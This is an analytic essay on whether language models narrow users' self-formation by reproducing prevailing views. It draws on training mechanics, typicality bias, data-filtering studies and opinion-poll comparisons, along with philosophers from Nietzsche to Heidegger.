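# Language models, dominant discourse and the formation of the self

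## The claim and the background it needs

A language model is a computer program that developers train to predict text and then, usually, train further to give answers that people prefer or that follow written rules. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, and so do many writing assistants, search engines and translation tools. Because models learn from text that people have already written, some philosophers worry that they repeat prevailing descriptions of life to users who can barely notice this or argue with it, and that those users then have less room to become something other than what the descriptions say.

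Suppose a woman who is raising her nephew with her sister asks a chatbot for a short paragraph about "my family" for a school newsletter and gives no details. The draft describes a husband, two children and a dog. Nothing in it is offensive, and she can correct it in one line, but she now has to describe her own household as a departure from it. A teenager who asks what a good working life looks like, and has no settled answer yet, may accept the chatbot's answer.

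OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document published with the model in March 2023, records a case of this kind. An early version of the model was asked "Who are the people getting married?" and offered several sample sentences. The couple were Lisa and Mark in every sentence that OpenAI printed. The released version declined to guess and asked for names. OpenAI chose the example to illustrate a bias, so it is evidence that the default existed but not of how often it appeared.

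Descriptions of individuals can be just as generic. *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations* (Longo and Kudina, 2026) discusses people who asked ChatGPT to describe them from their past chats. ChatGPT described one of them as "eloquent, reflective, intellectually curious", and that person remarked that the description "sounded like me without being about me". On Reddit, where users compared their descriptions, one joked that the description fitted "basically everyone on Reddit".

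### How a model produces text

In the first stage of training, a language model goes through an enormous body of text, the corpus, and predicts each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. A model scores highest when its probabilities match how often people continued similar texts in each possible way. If most wedding stories in the corpus have a bride and a groom, a well-trained model gives most of the probability to a bride and a groom.

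*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) attributes homogenization partly to next-token prediction, which it says favours likely continuations and smooths over outliers even when the data are sound. This goes too far as a claim about the training goal alone, because a model that matched its corpus perfectly would produce rare continuations as often as the corpus does. Much depends on how the software picks words and on the second stage of training.

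The model's output is a probability distribution, which lists the possible next tokens with a probability for each, and the software chooses from that list. Suppose, for simplicity, that the options are whole answers to the request about a family, with a married couple with children at 60 percent, a single parent at 25 percent, and all other households together at 15 percent. Software that draws at random according to these probabilities returns the married couple in about 60 answers out of 100, while software that always takes the most likely option returns it in all 100. Developers can also set a temperature, T. The software then raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.5 they become about 81, 14 and 5 percent, and at T = 2 about 47, 30 and 23 percent.

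Even faithful sampling does little to help the woman with the nephew, because she asks once and sees one answer. That answer will probably assume the majority's kind of household unless she describes her own.

The second stage is preference training, for which OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback with GPT-4. In the usual form of this method, raters compare answers to the same request, a second program is trained to predict their judgements as a score, and further training shifts the model toward answers that score well. Developers now also train models toward written standards. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company aims to train toward the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution, and also uses crowd workers to select preferred answers.

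Raters tend to favour answers to which the model already gave a high probability after the first stage of training, even when the alternatives are equally correct. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports this result, which comes from Zhang and colleagues. Researchers call the tendency typicality bias. Its effect is easy to calculate in a standard idealisation of preference training, where the final probability of an answer is proportional to p × exp(r/β). Here p is the answer's probability before preference training, r is its score, and β sets how close the model must stay to its earlier state. If the answers are equally good and the raters' preference for the familiar adds α log p to the score, the final probability is proportional to p raised to the power 1 + α/β. When α equals β, the power is 2, and the probability of the married couple rises from 60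 percent to 81, the same change that halving the temperature would produce.

Measurements also point to this stage. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which training on example answers preserved variety and preference training reduced it. After preference training, for 40 to 79 percent of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, all the answers to a given question had the same meaning. That may be the right outcome for a factual question, so Liu's result is better evidence of where variety is lost than of harm from losing it. Hamilton and Mimno traced a stock pattern in machine-written fiction, involving the name Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in the later-stage training data of one openly available model.

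Turning the temperature back up does not simply undo the narrowing, because it acts on every token and so makes nonsense more likely along with the unusual. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that higher temperatures are more strongly associated with incoherence than with novelty. Changing the request may work better. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a method in which the user asks for five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each, and then draws one from the list. Some of the missing variety is therefore still in the model, although few people would think to ask for it this way. Further training also does not always narrow a model's output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that training on example answers can leave output less or more varied than its target, depending on the model and the data.

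### Early warnings, 2021 to 2023

Discourse means the shared ways of speaking about a subject that determine what counts as normal, sensible or acceptable to say. The dominant discourse is the one that prevails in a society or a body of text through numbers, prestige or power. *Stop saying LLM* (2025) proposes the name "Large Discourse Model" because a training corpus contains what people have said about the world, and the model has access to the world only through those documents.

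Self-formation is the part a person plays in shaping who they become, by adopting, questioning and revising the values and descriptions they encounter. Its opposite is hetero-formation, in which others shape a person who plays no part in the process.

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues connected language models with dominant discourse. They argued that a very large corpus is not necessarily diverse, because who writes online, which sites stay welcoming, which pages a crawler finds and what the filters remove all favour the prevailing view. One widely used corpus dropped every page that contained any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them related to sex, and so also lost text from online communities that LGBTQ people had built for themselves.

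The second concern Bender, Gebru and colleagues raised was "value-lock", the risk that language models preserve older framings of social issues. Social movements work partly by changing how people talk. As Black Lives Matter grew, Wikipedia's editors covered shootings of Black people more fully and quickly, and created and updated articles on earlier incidents. A model whose training data predate such a shift still carries the older framing, and products that rely on the model spread it. The researchers doubted that even large corporations could afford to retrain their models often enough to keep up.

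That doubt looks weaker now, since the Anthropic system card dated 1 September 2026 gives the models' knowledge cutoff as June 2026. But newer data address only part of the concern, because a movement that the press ignores or distorts will be missing or distorted in this year's corpus too.

The example that later writers borrowed comes from *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, a survey that Weidinger and colleagues published in December 2021. They consider a model that defines "family" as a married man and woman with a blood-related child. Under this definition, other families do not exist. They add that such norms put a "psychological tax" on people who do not fit them or who are trying to change them.

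*The Indeterminate Self and Large Language Models*, Simon Fischer's 2022 master's thesis at the University of Twente, moved the question from groups to the individual self. Fischer took from Nietzsche the idea of a self with no fixed essence, and asked how contact with text from OpenAI's GPT-3 "debilitates self-formation".

The developer OpenAI then voiced the same concern in the 2023 system card, writing that AI systems would have even greater potential to reinforce whole ideologies and worldviews and to "cement them or lock them in, foreclosing future contestation, reflection, and improvement". It linked this forecast to the systems' wide adoption in areas central to learning and to the influence of usage data on the world they learn from. It expected this outcome unless people worked in advance on how to govern AI and share its benefits. OpenAI offered no measurements to support the forecast,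 and a formal model of lock-in came only later.

### The argument in five premises

Fischer and Bas de Boer quoted OpenAI's sentence at the start of *Negotiating Becoming* (2024), which turns these worries into a connected argument. It has five premises:

1. Models reproduce prevailing views in a fixed form.
2. Users take these views up.
3. What users write returns to the models and entrenches the views.
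4. Because models are invisible and incomprehensible, users cannot negotiate with them.
5. Self-formation needs negotiation.

Conclusion: language models constrain self-formation.

For Fischer and de Boer, a model is "fixed" in that it keeps sorting the world by categories from past text, even if its sentences vary. They grant that developers can adjust a model, but a person who hears an objection may revise a category on the spot. Negotiation, in their sense, is an exchange in which a person questions a meaning or value and either side may change as a result. Invisibility means that readers may not notice that a model produced what they are reading, and incomprehensibility means that they cannot find out why it produced that text rather than another.

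The two authors think every kind of user loses something. A user who agrees with the output feels no tension and has no prompt to change. One who disagrees feels tension but has nobody to argue with.

If people take up views that they cannot negotiate, and self-formation needs negotiation, then models constrain self-formation even if no user's writing ever reaches a training set. The feedback loop would make this constraint grow over time, and models' tendency to reproduce prevailing views would explain why it favours the status quo. Fischer and de Boer deny that models disable self-formation altogether. They call negotiation with models "difficult, if not impossible", but accept that users can reject or edit what they get.

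Premises 1 to 4 are largely empirical. Researchers can compare a model's answers with surveys of what people believe, measure opinions before and after people use a model, trace text from users into training data, and watch what people do when they dislike an answer. Premise 5 is philosophical because it depends on what a self is and what counts as a person's own part in making one.

Longo and Kudina dispute premise 4. They think that the demand to open the "black box" confuses how a system works with what is at stake in its use, and that people can judge and contest a description without knowing how the system produced it. One user in their examples told ChatGPT that he was a writer and not a photographer, and felt that he was negotiating his own portrait. Their material is a handful of blog posts, articles and online threads, which is enough to show that such exchanges happen. Such a correction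 changes the user's own conversation but does not by itself change what the model offers the next person, which is the kind of influence Fischer and de Boer find missing.

The empirical premises also need newer evidence, because most of what Fischer and de Boer cited concerns GPT-3, a 2020 model. They cited the make-up of its training data, of which 60 percent came from a general crawl of the web and 22 percent from a collection built on Reddit. They also cited a study in which GPT-3's stories linked women with family and emotions and men with politics, sports and war, and a test in which readers could not tell its news articles from human ones. For the feedback loop, they relied partly on an analogy with predictive policing, in which police patrol places with past arrests and the new arrests they make there seem to confirm the forecast.

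The original GPT-3 had been through only the prediction stage, so those results don't reflect whatever preference training adds or removes. The training data have also changed. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text, from sources that include other models' output and chats from users who allow this use or send feedback. The return path that premise 3 requires therefore exists, but it is still an open question whether the text that returns this way entrenches the views it expresses.

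## What self-formation is and what would constrain it

Premise 5, that self-formation needs negotiation, makes sense only if a person becomes someone through what she does and whom she deals with. Friedrich Nietzsche, Michel Foucault, José Ortega y Gasset and Martin Heidegger all held this view, on which the descriptions and values she finds around her matter a great deal. They rejected the view usually attributed to René Descartes, that the self is a thinking substance that exists complete before it meets anything else. If that view is right, other people's words can inform or mislead a self but cannot make it what it is. The four disagree about what part a person plays in her own formation, and therefore about what could take it away from her.

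### Nietzsche and the need to outgrow oneself

The argument about language models relies on a reading of Nietzsche that Ciano Aydin sets out in *Extimate Technology* (2021). It starts from "will to power", the one quality that Nietzsche attributed to all reality. On Aydin's reading, a power always strives for more, and it exists only in relation to another power that resists it. What looks like a stable thing is an organisation of competing forces that hold together for a time in some order of rank, not a finished thing that then enters into relations.

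A person is an organisation of this kind. Suppose a man wants to be a good father, to win admiration at work, and to have more time alone. He is the current arrangement of these wants, none of which alone is his real self, and the arrangement can change. Aydin calls this the Organization-Struggle Theory because a self needs organisation to keep its competing forces from pulling it apart, and struggle to drive it beyond its present state. A strong self, in this sense, holds together while containing a great deal of conflict. That conflict also makes it more fragile than a weak self, which has little to contain.

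The theory explains why a Nietzschean objects even to comfortable uniformity. Every self needs what Aydin calls ground-forms, old patterns that sort new impressions into familiar kinds. But a ground-form tends to outlast its usefulness, and a very successful one meets so little opposition that people take it for reality. A plausible example is the idea that a family is a married couple with children, a useful category that becomes a standard once nobody contests it.

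Hetero-formation, the opposite of self-formation, can therefore happen through too much conflict or too little. A teenager who faces more contradictory demands than he can put in order may obey the loudest. Another may live among people who agree with him so completely that he has nothing to put in order. This is the basis for the claim that language models fail the users who agree with them as well as those who disagree.

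Aydin sees gaps in Nietzsche's account. Nietzsche also wrote that a thing is as strong or as weak as it is, which would make any effort at self-formation pointless. To fill them, Aydin turns to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who thought that people form themselves by comparing their conduct with long-term ideals and slowly changing their habits. In one of Aydin's examples, a father who snaps at his children notices that calm works better, listens to his wife, tries counting to ten, and gradually becomes more patient. Much of his behaviour is still automatic, but he has influenced which habits he formed.

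He got his ideal of patience from somewhere. Aydin grants that society supplies most of people's ideals, including those that feel most personal, and does not look for a choice free of outside influence. Aydin cares about how much room a person has for "critical identification", which means deciding on reflection whether to make a desire or an ideal her own. For example, a couple in a society that expects both spouses to work may reject that expectation, usually by appealing to some other ideal, which somebody can question in turn. Aydin accepts that this questioning never ends, since that is a problem only for someone who wants a completely independent choice.

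### Foucault on borrowed practices and reversible power

Foucault spent much of his career studying how institutions such as asylums produce kinds of people, and late in life he turned to what people do to themselves. In *Technologies of the Self*, Foucault (1988) lists four types of technique, which people use to make things, to handle signs, to govern the conduct of others, and to transform themselves. With techniques of the last type, individuals work on their own "bodies and souls, thoughts, conduct, and way of being", alone or with help, to reach a state such as wisdom or happiness. His examples are ordinary practices from Greek and Roman antiquity. People took notes on themselves to reread, wrote letters to help their friends, and kept notebooks of truths they wanted to have ready. Pliny advised a friend to set aside a few moments a day, or several weeks, for a retreat into himself.

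The people who did this had not invented the practices. In the 1984 interview *The Ethics of the Concern for Self as a Practice of Freedom*, Foucault describes them as models that a person finds in his culture, "proposed, suggested, imposed upon him" by his society and social group. A Roman who kept a notebook borrowed that practice, just as the father borrowed his ideal of patience. So taking up a ready-made model, from a book or a chatbot, does not by itself turn influence into constraint.

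Foucault distinguishes power relations that can be reversed from those that have become fixed. He uses "power" for any relation in which one person tries to direct what another does, and he sees nothing inherently wrong with it. A teacher who knows more and tells pupils what to do exercises power, and so do lovers. Such relations can reverse, as when a younger man starts a conversation intimidated by an older one and ends up intimidating him. Foucault reserves "domination" for relations in which the imbalance has become permanent and leaves very little freedom. His example is marriage in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, when wives could deceive their husbands, pilfer money from them or refuse them sex, but these tricks never reversed the situation.

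By the reasoning of Foucault's marriage example, users' ability to rephrase, delete or leave does not answer the worry about language models if none of these options ever changes the relation. But most users can close a chat window far more easily than a wife in 1800 could leave her husband. Foucault also treats power as a relation between people, so the other party would have to be the company that trains the model, or the people whose views the model learned.

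Lagdameo (2025), in *Digital Governmentality*, places language models among the technologies of power, arguing that they quietly shape behaviour and determine what counts as true or relevant. D'Amato (2024), in *ChatGPT*, argues that the chatbot works with fixed assumptions about what exists and what has value, and that it cannot reflect on itself and reshape itself as a person can. Because negotiation requires participants who can do this, D'Amato proposes that developers build AI capable of forming itself. Both arguments are conceptual, and neither paper includes observations of users. Foucault's scheme also allows for a friendlier case, in which someone keeps a diary with a chatbot's help and rereads it every month, roughly as the Roman did with his notebook.

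### Ortega, Vallor and the backward-looking mirror

The Spanish philosopher Ortega y Gasset thought that human beings have to make themselves, whether they want to or not, and he called this autofabrication. Unlike a stone, a person has to decide what to do next, and these decisions settle who she will be. In his 1930s essay *History as a System*, Ortega described every human being as the novelist of his own life, whether original or a plagiarist. Even someone who copies the lives of others is therefore making a self.

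Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, applied this idea to AI in her book *The AI Mirror* (2024). According to Lee (2025), in *Jaehoon Lee reviews The AI Mirror*, her most original claim concerns time. People can imagine and bring about possibilities that past patterns don't contain, while language models extrapolate from data people have already produced. The danger is that people mistake this extrapolation for an account of everything they could become.

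In her inaugural lecture, *In a Mirror, Dimly*, Vallor compares AI to a mirror in which the trained model is the polished glass, the data is the light, and the output is the reflected image. She also argues that a person needs room to see several possible routes and try them out in order to reason, and that most AI products fill that room with a confident answer within moments. She compares this to a catapult that throws a robot onto a mountain top without anyone having learned to climb. If she is right, a teenager who asks what a good working life looks like may get a sensible answer but miss the practice of weighing one life against another, which he will need again at thirty.

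Current models can produce results that no person had reached, contrary to Vallor's claim that models can only return thoughts people have already had. She supports the claim with anecdotes from 2024. She asked a model which styles of art nobody has invented yet, and it suggested bio-sculpture and multi-sensory art, both of which exist. She also spent ten minutes on a similar question about stories. A narrower version of her claim still applies to ordinary use. When someone asks a model how people live, the answer is likely to describe lives that many people have already led and written about.

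*The AI Mirror* (Smith and Bakiner, 2025), a review of Vallor's book, quotes her statement that AI is "literally built to conserve the patterns of the past". But it also cites her example of Prudentia, the Roman figure of practical wisdom, whom artists showed holding a mirror that she uses to learn from the past and examine herself. A reflection of the past can therefore help or hinder self-formation, depending partly on whether the person knows that it is a reflection and whom it reflects.

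### Kierkegaard, Heidegger and the average

Søren Kierkegaard complained in 1846 that his age was "levelling" everything distinctive, and he blamed an abstraction, "the public". People attribute opinions to the public, but no particular person is the public or has to answer for those opinions. Heidegger developed a related idea in *Being and Time* (1927) under the name *das Man*, which translators render as "the They" or "the one", as in "one doesn't say such things". In everyday life, he argued, people enjoy themselves as one enjoys oneself, judge books as one judges them, and even avoid the crowd as one avoids it. These standards are hard to dispute because nobody in particular sets them.

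Law & Liberty's *ChatGPT and the Promise of Authenticity* points out that Heidegger used "inauthentic" to describe the ordinary, average way of being in the world, not as a moral verdict. The term therefore does not imply that people ought to escape that way of being. For Heidegger, living authentically means taking up possibilities from the shared world as one's own, knowing that one will die and that nobody else can live one's life. A woman who teaches at the village school and marries a neighbour may live as authentically as an artist.

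The Hedgehog Review (2024) applies these ideas to a wedding toast that a speaker hands over to a chatbot, and likens *das Man* to the spirit of large language models. In Heidegger's terms, the chatbot has "leaped in" for the speaker and taken away the work of finding words for a friend. Heidegger contrasted leaping in with help that hands the task back to the person. A chatbot that asked the speaker what he remembered about the groom, and wrote nothing, would come closer to that kind of help.

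Ressler (2023), in *Automated inauthenticity*, makes the most direct link between authenticity and the way models work. Ressler finds the output of language models dull and attributes this to the inauthenticity that Kierkegaard, Nietzsche and Heidegger described, since the systems statistically level down their training material. This explanation is incomplete, because much of the levelling happens after a model has learned its corpus. Ressler's conclusion is also about the systems. Applying it to the self-formation of users requires the further assumption that people absorb the averaged way of speaking from models much as they absorb it from *das Man*, which experiments would need to test.

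### Neighbouring ideas

Self-formation overlaps with several better-known ideas, and some objections to the argument about language models come from confusing it with them. Take Ana, who became a nurse in the town where her mother was a nurse.

A person's identity is who she is and takes herself to be, such as a nurse, a daughter or a Catholic. She could have acquired all of it without playing any part in the process, so a firm identity is not evidence of self-formation. Autonomy is her capacity to govern her life by values she accepts. She may do this well for forty years with the values she had at eighteen. Self-formation concerns how she acquired those values and whether she can still revise them.

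Authenticity in the popular sense means being true to a self that was there all along. Aydin denies that such a self exists, so on that view Ana can become a painter but cannot discover that she was "really" one. Freedom from manipulation is a separate idea. On most accounts, manipulation requires someone who bypasses a person's judgement for a purpose. Perhaps nobody ever manipulated Ana, but everyone she knew assumed that the daughters of nurses become nurses. The worry about dominant discourse is mostly about shared assumptions like this one, and it can remain even when a developer is entirely honest and well-meaning.

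The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of "value capture" comes closest to the worry about language models. In value capture, a person with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually as a number, and lets that version take over her reasoning. For example, someone buys a step counter for her health and ends up caring about the steps. Nguyen objects that she has adopted a ready-made value when she could have worked out one that fits her own life. Value capture doesn't need to be hidden, since she knows that the counter changed her and may even be pleased about it.

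A chatbot's paragraph about a good life is less crude than a step count, and a user can ask for a different paragraph. But like the step count, it offers a ready-made statement of a value to someone who has not yet worked out her own. Value capture also shows that a person's self-formation can be set back even when she sees clearly what is influencing her.

### When influence becomes constraint

All these accounts accept that other people and things shape the self, so constraint has to be something more specific than influence. Between them they suggest three signs. An influence constrains a person's self-formation when it has at least one of these effects over a period of time:

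- **Alternatives drop out of view.** She can no longer think of another way of living or speaking as possible for someone like her. This is what happens when a ground-form goes unopposed, or when answers fill up the room that Vallor says reasoning needs.
- **She cannot reflect on the influence.** She has no way of noticing it, or no chance to consider whether she accepts it. It is enough that she could do so later. Aydin's critical identification and the Roman notebooks both depend on this.
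- **She cannot answer back.** No objection of hers can change the source of the influence, or how the people around her take it. This comes from Foucault's distinction between reversible power and domination.

Each of these comes in degrees, so the test's results do too. The test does not consider how strong the influence is. It also does not require the person to resist, since she may look at the alternatives and keep what she has. In a 1980 conversation published as *An Interview with Michel Foucault* (Bess, 1988), Foucault said that human freedom comes from never accepting anything as "definitive, untouchable". Taken literally, that would count anyone with settled convictions as unfree, whereas the test requires only that a person be able to reopen the question.

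Answering back is the most debatable of the three. The Stoic Epictetus, who was born a slave, taught that people can govern their own judgements whatever their masters do. If he was right, someone can form herself under an influence that never responds. But most people need help from others to see where they have gone wrong. Aydin draws on the philosopher John Doris, who argues that people work with others to develop their values and the stories they tell about themselves, and that other people often expose a mismatch between what someone professes and what she does. The case that self-formation is constrained is weaker if only answering back is missing than if alternatives or reflection are missing too.

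A novel can influence a reader enormously without constraining her, and this may be self-formation at its best. Suppose she opens a novel about the First World War with no opinion on the subject and finishes it a pacifist. She may have had no wish to resist its influence while she was reading, but the novel has added a possibility that she had not seriously considered. She knows which book changed her mind and can reread it with a cooler head. Although she cannot alter the text, she can answer back by arguing about it with friends and reading its critics, and readers' arguments do change what a book means to the next generation.

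A writer who accepts a suggested phrase without noticing is harder to judge. She types "I am" in a job application, the software offers "passionate about", and she accepts it. If asked later, she may sincerely say that she chose the words because they are true. Aydin discusses a similar case, in which a shopper who means to eat healthily picks up healthy biscuits and gives health as his reason, although he took them because they were on the right-hand side of the shelf. Aydin thinks the choice can still be his despite the false explanation, depending on whether it fits goals that he has formed critically. If his trolley also contains the cream he is trying to give up, he is probably fooling himself.

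By the same reasoning, one suggested phrase hardly constrains the writer, because she could reread the letter, find the words hollow and delete them. Suggestions would constrain her if she accepted hundreds a week and none left a trace, since she would have no practical way to go back over them. If she also stopped searching for her own words, the alternatives would fade too. Whether she is constrained therefore depends on how often she accepts suggestions, whether she still habitually looks for her own words, and whether people can recognise such influence when someone points it out.

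In a closed community, a child may fail the test on every count. She meets no one who lives differently and reads no books from outside. Her elders teach her that doubt is a sin, which gives her a reason to avoid reflecting, and nothing changes if she objects. Aydin accepts that a very closed, totalitarian society can make critical self-formation virtually impossible. Yet every child takes on values before she can judge them, and without some values to start from she would never learn to judge. Failing the test at five is therefore normal, but it becomes a constraint if the community never supplies what she needs later. Aydin's examples of what a whole society can provide include democratic rules, informed consent and the possibility of opting out. Amish communities are an intermediate case. Their young people choose for themselves whether to accept baptism, but most have left school after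 the eighth grade and know rather little about life outside.

### Premise 5 without Nietzsche

The test borrows from Nietzsche but does not depend on his theory of reality, which is fortunate because scholars disagree about what that theory is. *The Will to Power as Naturalist Critical Ontology* contends that will to power is a critical description of what reality is not, which Nietzsche used to reject ideas such as free will and physical atoms. On this reading, will to power tends towards resistance itself, not towards gathering power or overcoming resistance. If that is right, we cannot infer from will to power that selves grow by overcoming themselves.

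Scholars also disagree about what kind of struggle Nietzsche had in mind. According to *Nietzsche's Philosophy of Conflict and the Logic of Organisational Struggle*, "hard" readers take him to be mainly recommending unmeasured and destructive conflict such as war. Negotiation is much milder, and anyone who wants to find it in Nietzsche has to choose passages carefully. *Nietzsche on Conflict, Struggle and War* offers some help, because it finds an account of healthy organisation in the later writings that doesn't rely on his earlier metaphysical assumptions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nietzsche* article also helps, because it presents the self as an organisation of competing drives, a psychological claim that could be true even if the rest of reality is nothing like that.

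A deeper difficulty is that critics of language models usually worry most about people whom the prevailing descriptions already leave out, and Nietzsche did not share this concern. As Aydin explains, he rejected the idea that all people have equal rights and values, saw democracy as the heir of Christianity, and expected new ways of living to come from rare individuals who stand apart from the crowd. In *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*, the prophet tries to frighten his listeners with a portrait of the "last human", who wants nothing except to stay as he is, but they recognise themselves in it and are not repelled. Nietzsche despised such people, so anyone who thinks that their lives matter equally needs some other reason for telling them that they are missing something.

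Two families of theory could supply one. On endorsement accounts, a desire is a person's own if she stands behind it on reflection. In Harry Frankfurt's classic version, from 1971, she must want that desire to be the one that moves her to act. John Christman later added the condition that she would not reject the desire if she considered how she came to have it. This fits the unnoticed phrase well, since "passionate about" would be the writer's own if she learned where it came from and was happy to keep it.

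Endorsement alone can't show that someone in the closed community is self-governing, because a thorough upbringing can produce the endorsement too. Theories of relational autonomy address this by looking at the person's surroundings. They hold that people acquire and exercise self-government through relations with others, and that some relations undermine it. Andrea Westlund, for example, ties autonomy to a readiness to answer for one's commitments when others question them. Aydin illustrates how far such abilities depend on other people with the pianos in Dutch railway stations. Someone whose surroundings do nothing to encourage music can still learn to play on them, but only because somebody decided to put them there.

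Using these ideas, we can restate premise 5 as the claim that a person helps shape her values to the extent that she can see alternatives to them, reflect on how she came by them, and dispute them with others who may respond. This version applies equally to everyone and includes no claim about the nature of reality. Researchers can also look for each condition by checking what range of answers people receive, whether they notice an influence, and what happens when they object.

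The new wording gives up some of what made the original argument striking. On this version, a user who has seen other pictures of family life and still prefers the model's loses nothing, whereas the Nietzschean would say that she has stopped growing. Uniformity is now bad only when it removes alternatives that somebody might have wanted. And the person who responds to an objection does not have to be the one who caused it. If the woman raising her nephew dislikes the chatbot's picture of a family as a husband, two children and a dog, she can talk it over with her sister, and that may do as much for her as any reply from the chatbot.

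## Whose views language models reproduce

Premise 1 is that models reproduce prevailing views, and a view can prevail in four ways. It can be the most common view in a model's training text, the view most people hold, the view of powerful or prestigious people, or the view a developer or government has chosen for the model. Evidence that a view prevails in one of these ways is often not evidence that it prevails in another.

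In American politics, the views most common in training text can differ widely from those of voters, the government and the companies that build the models. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) found 1.66 to 6.29 times as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones in samples of the training text of three openly documented models. American voters split almost evenly in the 2024 presidential election. Power and prestige are also divided, since a Republican has held the presidency since January 2025 while most professors at leading universities are to the left of the average voter. And xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has tried to move its model away from what its owner, Elon Musk, regards as left-wing bias. A left-leaning answer from a chatbot would therefore agree with the most common kind of political text, about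 half of voters and most professors, but not with the White House or xAI's aims.

### How text becomes a default answer

Developers make the first selection when they collect and filter text. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) searched 12 open training corpora for African American English, a variety with its own consistent grammar. More than 30 million people speak it, roughly one American in eleven, but it made up only 0.007 percent of the documents in one general corpus and no more than 0.18 percent in any. Part of this gap exists because many people who speak a dialect at home write in the standard language. Filtering widens it. Most of the 16 automatic filters tested, which remove text that looks toxic, foreign or low in quality, were more likely to keep mainstream English than African American English.

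The C4 corpus shows the effect of one filter, the list of "bad" words that Bender, Gebru and colleagues had criticised. Deas and colleagues report that the list removed about 8 percent of all documents but 37 percent of those that a classifier had labelled as African American English. The classifier applied this label too broadly. Native speakers who checked a sample found features of the variety in fewer than half of the texts, and many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names. Some of the remaining material was song lyrics or posts from corporate social media accounts. A model trained on such a corpus therefore learns about these speakers partly from performers and advertisers.

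The political imbalance has a similar history. In the first-stage corpora that Ceron and colleagues examined, only about 5 percent of documents had a clear political leaning, and left-leaning ones outnumbered right-leaning ones by about two to one. The later-stage data for one of the models, Olmo 3, contained less political material but leaned further left, by 6.3 to 1 in the example answers and 4.5 to 1 in the preference data. The true ratios may be higher, because the two other language models that classified the documents missed more left-leaning pieces than right-leaning ones in a test on news articles. Across eight policy issues, the stances in the training text correlated strongly with those in the models' answers (r = 0.88), and in most cases they already matched before the second stage of training. Eight issues are too few to prove that the data caused the models' stances, but the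 result is what one would expect if they did.

Preference training then reweights what the model has learned. Suppose a corpus splits 60/40 between two views on whether adult children should take in their ageing parents. Raters think answers expressing either view are equally good, but slightly favour whatever sounds familiar. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula for typicality bias introduced earlier. When quality is equal, the final probability of each view is proportional to its original probability raised to the power g = 1 + α/β, where α is how strongly raters favour the familiar and β sets how close the model must stay to its earlier state.

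With g = 2, the 60 and 40 percent become 0.36 and 0.16, which rescale to about 69 and 31 percent. Software that always picks the most likely answer turns the split into 100 and 0 percent.

*Verbalized Sampling* tested whether α is above zero by taking 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct and checking which answer they found more helpful. It estimated α at 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which model supplied the original probabilities. These figures cannot be used to calculate g for any commercial model, because β varies between developers and the estimate used average probabilities per token, not probabilities of whole answers. Collecting more ratings would not remove the effect, because it persists as preference data grow, according to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*.

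Under the same formula, raters can overturn a majority. If they score the 40 percent view higher by an amount equal to β, its weight is multiplied by about 2.7, and with g = 2 it ends up with about 55 percent. Frequency in the corpus decides the outcome only when raters are close to indifferent between the views. A narrow lead can also become a near-certainty in other ways. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models gave the same option in more than 94 percent of calls on tasks where the options should have come up equally often. On some tasks the odds in favour of that option exceeded a million to one, too high for any available temperature setting to undo.

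Developers also write defaults into published rules, which at least give critics a text to dispute. Anthropic's constitution calls for even-handedness on contested political topics, and under OpenAI's Model Spec, the model should not steer users towards an agenda. Someone still has to decide which topics are contested. Few people would want a balanced answer on whether slavery was wrong, but many disagree about whether the morality of divorce is settled, and the answer varies by country.

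### Comparing models with opinion polls

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus et al., 2023) was the first large comparison between models and the public. It used OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions taken from Pew Research surveys of Americans. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues put the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and recorded the probability that each model gave to each answer. They then scored how closely these probabilities matched the answers of the American public and of 60 groups within it, with 1 meaning a perfect match. For example, if every respondent to a question with four ordered answers chose "a great deal" and the model always chose "a fair amount", the score would be about 0.67, because the two answers are one step apart out of a possible three.

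On most topics the models matched the public about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change. Models that had been through only the prediction stage came closest to people with moderate views and lower incomes. OpenAI's later models came closest to liberal, well-educated and wealthier people, a profile resembling that of the raters whom the company had described in an earlier paper. Two OpenAI models illustrate the difference:

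| Group | davinci (prediction only) | text-davinci-003 (preference-trained) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The preference-trained model scored lower for every group, including liberals, whom it resembled most only because it was even further from everyone else. Santurkar and colleagues attributed this to the model usually putting more than 99 percent of its probability on a single answer. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99 percent, although many Democrats disapproved of him. Its answers tended towards the most common opinion among liberals and moderates and did not reflect disagreement within those groups. Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group improved the match slightly, but models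 still matched some groups better than others.

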